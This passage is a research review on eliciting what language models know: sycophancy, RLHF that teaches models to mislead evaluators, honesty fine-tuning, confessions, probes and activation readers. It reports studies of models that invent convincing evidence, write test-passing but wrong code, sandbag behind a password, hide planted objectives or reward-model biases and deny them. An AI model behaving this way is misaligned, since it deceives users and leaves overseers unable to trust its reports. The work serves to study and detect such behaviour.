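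Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites documentation of the April 2025 withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and of a later training reward meant to reduce it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported having Claude train models on its own to improve their scores on benchmarks for several failures, including sycophancy. Such scores need careful interpretation, because Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five different ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and noted that existing research hadn't examined whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

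### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

An assistant can also learn what convinces evaluators in general, and its wrong answers then need not agree with any opinion stated in the prompt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. For questions about long passages, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a reward model built from either general chat preferences or people's judgements of arguments on this task. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

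They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
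| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote themselves, which were not used in its training. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks.

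Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answer. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from flaws in the reward and was a form of error copying, in which the reward rated some wrong answers as good and training made the models produce more of them.

It is less clear that the networks had information that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected when another model, deliberately trained to write flawed code, was doing so. On their own models, the probe did little better than guessing. Either the networks didn't represent their mistakes as mistakes, or a probe built from the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was the wrong tool. The study covers two tasks and small models, and evaluators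 with more time might have caught more of the errors.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extends this work to invented references, comparing the supervised, preference and final stages of ordinary post-training. Someone has to look up a reference to tell whether it is real, and preference collection usually skips that step. The researchers preregistered their analysis. If their probe found nothing, they would take this, as Wen and colleagues had, as a sign that detectors trained on deliberate deception don't carry over to unintended deception.

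### Describing the evaluator to the model

These studies suggest repairing the feedback, but some defects in it will remain. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the defects in and describes them. Each training prompt includes a sentence about who will judge the answer and how reliable that judge is. After training, the prompt describes an ideal judge that never appeared in the training prompts. Harris and colleagues present the method as a response to ELK. They hope the network already contains some information about what an ideal judge would want, and that the descriptions will let it use that information.

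Their first experiment used 6,300 political writing requests, with each answer written from one of four slanted editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with adapters. One was trained without descriptions of the positions, one with the correct description of each answer's position, and one with randomly chosen descriptions. At test time, the prompt asked for an unbiased perspective. The model trained with correct descriptions treated opposing views even-handedly on 64.8% of 1,350 new pairs of requests, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with random ones.

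The starting model scored 82.0%. Training on slanted answers lowered the score by about 32 points, and the correct descriptions prevented about 15 points of that loss, a little under half. Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect, because a Claude model graded the answers and a closely related one wrote the training data.

The second experiment is nearer to ELK, because the network almost certainly has the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sees a one-digit addition and a user's result, and has to say whether the result is right. Before any training, it approved nearly every wrong sum. The reward then depends on a suggestibility score *s*:

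| The user's sum is | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so its average was 1. Without a description of *s*, approving a wrong sum earns the same average reward as correcting it, so this reward doesn't push the model away from its habit. If the prompt states *s* as a percentage, the model can learn to correct the user when suggestibility is low. At test time, the prompt gave suggestibility as 0%.

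Without descriptions, the trained model wrongly approved a sum in 47.9% of all its answers, almost unchanged from 47.4% before training. With correct descriptions the figure was 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The results with descriptions are averages over nine runs with different random seeds. The model learned to use the description in six of those runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

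The test at 0% was also easier than it sounds. Training included values of *s* below 1, where honesty earned more reward than agreement, so the model only had to extend a pattern that had been rewarded. Harris and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to keep by testing at *s* = 0.25, inside the range they had otherwise held out.

Both experiments concern error copying, since the training signal was biased and the descriptions helped the model discount the bias. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a description of an evaluator can be inaccurate, although they think describing how one judges is easier than judging correctly. They also acknowledge that a model might treat the ideal evaluator as implausible and behave as it would for the real ones.

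Hidden imitation poses a further difficulty. Labellers of the SmartVault's footage could note how many cameras they had checked, and the owner could then ask for the answer that suits a labeller who had checked everything. The model might respond with what its network has worked out about the diamond. It might equally respond with what people imagine a very careful inspector would conclude, which would make it the more thorough human simulator that better labels failed to rule out. One-digit sums can't distinguish these two responses, because any attentive person would give the same answer as the ideal evaluator.

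## Can further fine-tuning make the assistant report what it knows?

If post-training has taught an assistant to repeat mistakes or please its users, developers can fine-tune it again, this time only for honesty. The assistant still shares its weights with the network it reports on, and the extra training is meant to change which of the network's information reaches its answers. Researchers can write training examples only where they know the honest answer, so the method works only if the honesty carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

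### Honesty training on unrelated examples

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and changes to activations as ways of making Anthropic's Claude models more honest. They call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model did not mean to mislead. They ruled out training on labelled examples from the situations they tested, because developers would have no such examples in the cases that matter most.

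Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best. To build these examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote about 10,000 system prompts (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) designed to make a model deceive, such as an instruction for a car-repair assistant to play down serious safety faults. In half of the examples, a user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and the assistant is trained to admit that it does. In the other half, the assistant has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal, and it is trained to admit that this was dishonest.

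Wang and colleagues tested the result in five settings.

| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | Picks wrong multiple-choice answers when the user implies a harmful purpose |
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | States falsehoods when its assigned role creates pressure to lie |
| Password lock | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
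| Secret side constraint | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing of it |
| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | Writes what it has learned that reward models favour, and denies having this goal |

The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average before any intervention and 52% after honesty training. Adding a prompt that describes a mode for completely honest text raised the average to 65%. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text clearly helped less, so the gain didn't come only from the three altered models forgetting how to conceal things.

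The best combination produced about 80% honest answers or more in the harm-pressure, MASK and side-constraint settings, although half of the training data resembles MASK. The auditing game was the hardest setting, with 36% honest answers after honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. Repeated prompting is simpler than training and was also competitive. In every setting except the side constraint, four attempts with the best honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer more often than a single attempt by the honesty-trained model. This helps only an auditor who can tell which of the four answers is honest.

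Wang and colleagues also tried to give the network a second character, called up by a marker in the prompt, that would write only honest text. This worked no better than ordinary honesty training. The second character still sometimes lied, and training it to be honest made the normal assistant more honest too, so the marker did not keep the two characters separate when they used the same weights.

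### Planted secrets and ordinary knowledge

Three of the five settings use secrets that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Answers about a planted secret are easy to grade because researchers know exactly what the secret is, but it may behave differently from knowledge that a network learned in pre-training.

The password-locked model may believe its wrong answers are right, because it learned to imitate the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 whenever the password was missing. To look for signs that it knew they were wrong, Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message. This simulated user claimed there was a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

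Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. A network trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may only learn to repeat the words. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One had learned that its user was female. When it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, its reasoning mentioned her gender and it chose the feminine verb forms, but when asked directly, it denied knowing her gender. Its behavior in the translation is much better evidence that it held the belief it denied. Cooney and colleagues note, however, that relying on such evidence limits tests to lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

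Planted secrets are also unusually easy to put into words. The auditing-game model learned its secret partly from invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The network already had an English description of what it later denied, so honesty training only had to stop the model from denying it. None of the five settings tests knowledge that nobody has put into words. Reporting that knowledge would require new rules for translating it into words.

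In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found concealment that researchers had not created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid some political subjects, and the Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions on such subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

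They then fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on honesty examples that had nothing to do with politics. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The training data contained none of these facts, so the network must already have had them. Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with honesty, because training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, perhaps by undoing some of the censorship. Training on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made the Qwen3 models' answers less truthful. No method removed every falsehood.

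This is the best evidence that honesty training can recover information that ordinary post-training suppressed. But it can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because anyone who had read uncensored histories of the protests would list the same facts.

### Learning to admit mistakes

*Spilling the Beans* used far less data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears in two training examples, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples taught it both to make some mistakes and to admit them.

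The test was quite different from the training. In tasks of 20 to 150 turns, a system prompt gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task it tutored a user while trying to get a suspicious link to them. Afterwards an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The researchers scored the replies with F1, which is high only if the model admits most of its hidden objectives and rarely claims one it doesn't have. The original model never admitted anything and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model averaged 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

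The researchers also varied the training data to find out what produced this effect. When they trained only on the admissions, with the mistakes supplied as text, the model no longer revealed any details of its objectives. It seems to have needed practice admitting mistakes it would make itself.

In another variant, which matters more for latent knowledge, the researchers collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training examples labeled that answer false, which it was, most of the honesty on the hidden-objective tasks disappeared. When they labeled it true, as the model apparently believed, much of the honesty returned. Correct labels can therefore teach a model to misreport its own beliefs, much as a correct label about an obscure painter's birthplace can teach it to guess. To train honesty, developers need to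 know what the model believes, which the researchers could learn here by asking the same question ten times.

The hidden-objective test requires little latent knowledge, because the objective is written in the model's prompt and anyone who read the prompt could report it. The test measures whether the model is willing to disclose something it has been told to hide. Fine-tuning also reduced how often the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction, from 72% to 61%. Some of the admissions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the instruction to hide the objective, although the researchers doubt that this is the main cause. They also caution that the result may not extend to objectives that a model acquires in training.

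### Rewarding the report separately

Honesty training can conflict with the rest of post-training. Suppose an assistant makes a program pass its tests by writing the expected results into the code. If one grade covers everything the assistant writes, and the answer scores 1 when the grader believes the program works but 0.2 when the assistant admits the trick, training favours hiding it.

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes it as a self-report that earns a reward for honesty independently of the answer. For a request *q*, an answer *y* and a confession *c*, the idea amounts to

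total reward = *r*(*q*, *y*) + *h*(*q*, *y*, *c*)

where *r* grades the answer and *h* grades only the honesty of the confession. Because *r* doesn't depend on *c*, the program keeps its reward of 1 whatever the confession says. If admitting the trick earns 1 and denying it earns 0, the totals are 2 and 1, and training favours the admission.

Training the confession with its own loss restores part of the separate reporter's independence. The SmartVault's reporter also had its own loss, though here the same weights write both the answer and the confession. Giving the report a separate space does not have the same effect as giving it a separate reward. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* used only a prompt to ask for a self-report in the same output as the answer, and the report mirrored the answer's claims.

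Rewarding the confession separately from the answer doesn't remove the human simulator, because a grader who misses a trick in the answer will reward a confession that denies it, just as a mistaken label would. Training the confession also changes the weights that produce the answers, so it could affect the answers too.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) avoid that side effect by putting the honest reporter in an adapter. The adapter is turned on only after the assistant has written its answer, so it can review the answer but can't change it. They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit invented biases of a reward model and to deny doing so. The adapter's training data included none of these biases.

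| Reviewer | Biased answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The altered model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The adapter's written reviews often named the particular bias, which an outside reader could not have known. This is a stricter test than hiding an objective in a prompt, though the bias was still planted.

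In the best version, the adapter is active while the network rereads the conversation, so the review is based on a second pass through altered weights. Dietz and colleagues also tried switching the adapter on only when the review begins, so that it works from exactly the activations the assistant produced. Overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They suggest that an adapter that is active throughout can learn to strengthen the signs of misbehaviour as it reads. They trained each version once and reported the result for the best of several wordings of the review question.

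*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further by rewarding only accuracy. It adds an "observer" to the roles of user and assistant and trains it to answer questions about the assistant in the third person. Some questions ask what the assistant will do with a prompt. Others ask why the assistant answered as it did, for instance when a hidden instruction told it to talk like a pirate. The labels come from the assistant's behaviour and the known instructions. The observer uses the same adapted weights as the assistant, and extra training steps keep the assistant's outputs close to those of the original Qwen3.6-27B.

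The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as sycophancy, deliberately wrong answers, cheating on coding tasks and false claims to have run code. Asking the assistant itself gave an average AUROC of 0.776, where 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues' honesty training raised this to 0.864, or 0.884 with an honesty prompt. Training the assistant on the observer's kind of questions, in the first person, gave 0.877, and the observer reached 0.907. A separate role therefore helped, but the margin is small, and one of the tests had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score when it answered immediately.

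### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

So far, shared weights have been a reason to doubt the assistant's honesty, because they make it easy to imitate people. They might also help, if a network can describe its own workings more accurately than an outsider could. Researchers call this possibility privileged access.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested it by training models on the results of experiments on a network. In symbols, the training is

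minimise over *φ*: average of −log *p*(*E* | *q*; *φ*), with *E* = *T*(*M*, *q*)

*M* is the network under study, which stays fixed. *T* is an experiment on *M*, *q* is a question about that experiment, and *E* is the result described in words. *φ* stands for the weights of the model that learns to explain.

The researchers used three kinds of experiment. In one, they take a feature from a dictionary of the network's activations, insert its vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and ask what kind of text activates the feature. In another, the network reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what. In the third, they add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and ask how the answer would change without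 the hint.

| Experiment | Network under study | Trained copy of it | Another trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Replacing activations | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |

The figure for features is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the description matches a reference. The other figures are percentages of exactly correct predictions. Copies of the network did best in all three experiments and needed little data. With 0.8% of the feature examples, the Llama copy reached 71% to 89% of its final score, depending on the measure.

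For features, a copy's advantage seems to come from having similar activations. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as a copy did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The 70B model made up much of the difference after Li and colleagues trained a layer to convert one model's activations into the other's. Similar activations can't explain the copy's advantage in the hint experiment, where the explainer sees only text. There, a copy may be able to work out what it would have answered without the hint, which another network can't do.

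They also tested an assistant, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It learned to describe the base model's features as well as a copy of the base model did, with a score of 77.1. On whole activations, which were not in the training data, it scored 46.9 and the copy scored 49.7. Post-training only slightly reduced the assistant's ability to learn to describe the base model's internals.

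Later work disagrees about how general this advantage is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's responses to changed prompts, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites work by Song and colleagues in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they guessed other models' temperatures.

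This disagreement may come partly from the kind of question asked. An outsider can learn from examples how a model usually reacts to changed prompts, but it can't learn what one particular activation does from any number of examples.

The observer experiment included the same comparison. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647. But another outside model averaged 0.828 without this training, just by reading the transcripts, and such a reader roughly matched the observer when given time to reason. Sharing weights therefore probably helps much less than the comparison with the two trained models suggests.

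### From checkable answers to uncheckable ones

In all these tests, researchers knew the right answer because they had written the hidden objective, chosen the password or looked up the history of the protests. The tests measure whether honesty carries over from one kind of checkable question to another, and it often does. They can't show what happens on questions that people get wrong without realizing it.

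Some results suggest that models can describe things their training never stated in words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented characters with randomly generated preferences, but never trained them to report those preferences. After further training, the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match its choices, but smaller models' reports did not clearly do so. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, and concluded that their self-reports can reveal more than the training data does. Its method worked least well on a model trained on the names of German cities.

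One advantage of training on questions about a model's own behaviour is that developers can check the answers by running the model, without relying on what people believe about it. In the SmartVault, they could ask what the predicted footage would show if someone moved the camera a metre to the left, then run the predictor to check. A reporter that says what a viewer would expect gets this wrong whenever a photograph covers the lens, even if no viewer suspects it. Developers can therefore get correct labels for some cases that people misjudge, but only where the trick affects a prediction that someone thinks to ask for.

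Most of what an assistant knows is not about its own behaviour. For example, it might repeat a popular mistake about a medicine even though its network has information that points the other way. An observer trained on behaviour can accurately report that the assistant will recommend the medicine, and that it would do so whoever asked. Both reports would be scored as fully correct without covering whether the medicine works.

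## What does a reporter kept outside the weights recover that the assistant does not say?

To find out whether a network has information against a medicine that the assistant recommends, developers can use the design in the ELK report. They leave the post-trained network unchanged and train a separate reporter on its activations. When the reporter answers a question correctly and the assistant gets it wrong, the reporter has recovered information that the assistant left out.

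When the network is frozen, a size limit again restricts the reporter. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,097 trainable parameters. At about two bits each, they can hold roughly 8,000 bits, far fewer than the hypothetical million-bit model of human reasoning. The probe is too small to work out what a person would say, but if the network has already worked that out, the probe can read the result as easily as it reads a fact.

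### Alice and Bob

To test probes, researchers need a model that has the right answer and gives a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues made such models. They assembled twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, with three about cities, five about arithmetic, and the rest about book authors, science, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence implies another. Each question has a correct label and a wrong one that follows a rule. For addition, the rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so "41 + 32 = 83" counts as true and "41 + 32 = 73" as false. For capitals, the rule treats the largest city in a region as its capital.

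Fine-tuning eight base models on each set separately gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt named Alice and wrong when it named Bob, so each model learned to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob.

The researchers then froze each network and trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts. The truth and the model's output agree on those prompts, so a probe could learn to follow either one. They differ on Bob's prompts, which can therefore show which one a probe learned to follow, much as the well-fitted photograph distinguishes the SmartVault's reporters.

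The measure resembles the performance gap recovered (PGR) from the weak-to-strong experiments, but uses AUROC instead of accuracy. The gap runs from the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels to the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of this gap on Bob's prompts without training on any of them.

A stricter test also changed the difficulty. The probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder arithmetic questions used larger numbers, and harder book questions were about books with fewer reader ratings. On average, the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied widely, from 0.92 on a question about hemispheres to 0.40 on science. The results for capitals and authors mean little, because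 fine-tuning barely taught the wrong answers and the floor was close to the ceiling.

Fine-tuning had changed what the models said, but probes could still recover the right answer. Most of the models were fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters, which might have disturbed the network less than ordinary post-training does, so Mallen and colleagues repeated the work with full fine-tuning on all but the largest model. The best probe then recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the adapters on the same models, so the knowledge was somewhat harder to read but mostly still there.

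The design favours this result because half of the fine-tuning examples had correct labels, so the network had to keep computing correct answers for Alice. Training on Bob's labels alone would not have required this.

The researchers also did the reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, those probes didn't follow the model's output either. The network seems to represent Bob's answer even when it is about to give Alice's. This is a problem for a reporter, because if the activations contain both the truth and a particular person's mistake, which one the probe recovers depends on the labels used to train it.

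### Reading before the answer is settled

Probes on middle layers kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, whereas probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output. The last layer still contained information about the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. But developers wouldn't have those labels, and a probe trained only on trustworthy cases can learn a pattern that tracks the output.

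Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance, measured on held-out questions similar to the training ones. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first layer that scores at least 0.88. This rule serves the purpose that Christiano and colleagues intended for a penalty on late results, and it needs no labels from Bob. It should help less with common misconceptions, because a text predictor may compute them in earlier layers than the facts.

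Two of their probes rely on consistency and use labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true". One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. It almost never followed the output, but on the hard questions it recovered only 54% of the gap. When the researchers trained it on all of the prompts, including Bob's, that fell to 15%. In one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions lowered its recovery from 67% to about zero.

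A further method gives up on finding the right answer and only flags answers that the network produced in an unusual way. For each of Alice's easy questions, Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at every layer and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them. The distance of a new case from the centre of this distribution,

distance = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

measures how odd it is, where *x* is the new list of probe outputs, *μ* is the average list and Σ records how the outputs vary together. With the best probes this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. It suits a network that usually reads out the truth and sometimes does something else. An assistant that imitates people on every question, including the easy ones, would look normal throughout.

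### What an assistant recognises but doesn't produce

Quirky models have a planted gap between knowledge and output. To look for a gap that nobody planted, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied three ordinary assistants, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For a question with several correct wordings and several plausible wrong answers,

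*K* = share of (correct, wrong) pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

An external score uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model outputs, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average *K* than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

In one of their examples, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores for six candidate answers.

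| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

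Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs, each pairing one correct candidate with one wrong one. The probe ranks the correct candidate higher in all eight, although the model would write "BMW" about three times in four.

For each model, the full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues collected the answer the model gives to each question when it picks the most likely token at each step, along with 1,000 random samples, and added the correct answer if the samples didn't contain it. Another language model graded these candidates, and a manual check found that it was more than 99% accurate.

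The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired the model's right answer to each question with a wrong one, which they got by sampling more randomly until the model made a mistake. If they had trained the probe on whatever the model said, right answers would have come mostly from familiar questions and wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe might have learned to detect familiarity. Restricting the training set to questions the model could answer forces the probe to distinguish true from false answers to the same question. It also means that developers need questions whose answers they can check.

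The probe's average *K* beat the best external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to check it. Asking an assistant to judge candidate answers can therefore recover some of what it fails to say, without access to its activations. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, and a better checking prompt might close more of the gap.

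All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. These included 9% of all questions where the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The practical gain was small. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave a right answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for choosing the sample with the highest overall probability and 21.2% for picking the likeliest token at each step. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the probe's figure to 32.0%. A probe of this kind only scores the answers it is given, so it can't choose the correct answer unless that answer is already among the candidates.

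It is also unclear how the hidden knowledge bears on honesty. Nobody had an interest in making Gemma say "BMW", and a failure to retrieve a name explains the mistake better than a tendency to please users. Gekhman and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether post-training widened the gap or narrowed it. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database, so a probe that tracked what well-informed people believe would have scored just as well as one that tracked the facts.

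### Readers that answer in words

A reporter that could describe the contents of activations in words would not need candidates. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model to do this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model first writes an instruction that gives the target model some trait, along with a question about the trait and its answer. The target model processes the instruction, and the researchers save its activations. The second model receives the activations and the question and learns to give the answer. Pan and colleagues report that it beat probes at tasks such as uncovering hidden system prompts.

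The method resembles the training that taught models to describe their own features, but the reader has to answer many kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it with more varied training data. Their reader, which they call an oracle, is a copy of the target model with an adapter. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector *v*, followed by an ordinary question. After the second layer, the researchers change the reader's own activation *h* at each placeholder to

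*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

which rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. If *h* has length 50 and *v* has length 200, the reader gets a quarter of *v*.

The reader trained on about a million examples. In some it answered questions about the target's system prompt, in others it answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and in the rest it had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it had received. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text.

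Karvonen and colleagues tested the readers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. None of the readers had been trained on activations from such a model. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. On models that followed an encoded instruction and hid it, the reader scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. A much simpler method, letting the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", remained competitive. The readers matched or beat the best methods of that sort on two of the three kinds of secret.

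### Whose knowledge is it?

A reader of this kind has billions of weights, which hold everything pre-training taught it about the world and about what people say. The argument that a small reporter can't model human reasoning therefore no longer applies. Penalising the size of the reader's adapter wouldn't restore that argument, because the adapter only has to draw on knowledge the copied model already has.

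Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether readers use the activations. They used an existing benchmark in which a reader is given activations from a text that mentions, for example, a country, and must name a fact such as its currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, a reader trained by the LatentQA method averaged 64%, the same as the ordinary model given the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model averaged 68% and the reader 61%.

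They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary assistant. This assistant matched the LatentQA-trained reader on most of the tasks. In SmartVault notation, *z* contains enough to rebuild the footage *v*, and a reader that has rebuilt *v* can produce the human simulator's H(*q*, *v*, *a*) without using anything else the predictor computed.

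To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and gave the reader activations from prompts about those people.

| What the target learned | Reader's accuracy on the person's country |
|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the associations of each name | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 3% |
| Invented people with invented attributes | 0% |

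The apparent success in the first row may come from guessing, since a reader can guess a country from a name. When guessing stopped working, the reader recovered almost nothing, even though the targets had learned the invented attributes.

In the opposite test, which is more worrying, the researchers taught the facts about the invented people to the reader and not to the target. A faithful reader would have found none of these facts in the target's activations, but this one gave the "right" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so a guess would be right about one time in ten. The lowest figure may therefore be luck, but the highest is not, and it shows that the reader attributed facts to the target that only the reader had been taught.

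Karvonen and colleagues later repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. More varied training raised the reader's accuracy on the open models from about 5% to 14%. The reader had never seen these facts, so the improvement probably comes from the activations. Still, 14% is low, because the fine-tuned models weren't concealing the facts and answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Accuracy was higher on Claude Haiku 3.5, at 35%, although the extra training data made no clear difference there.

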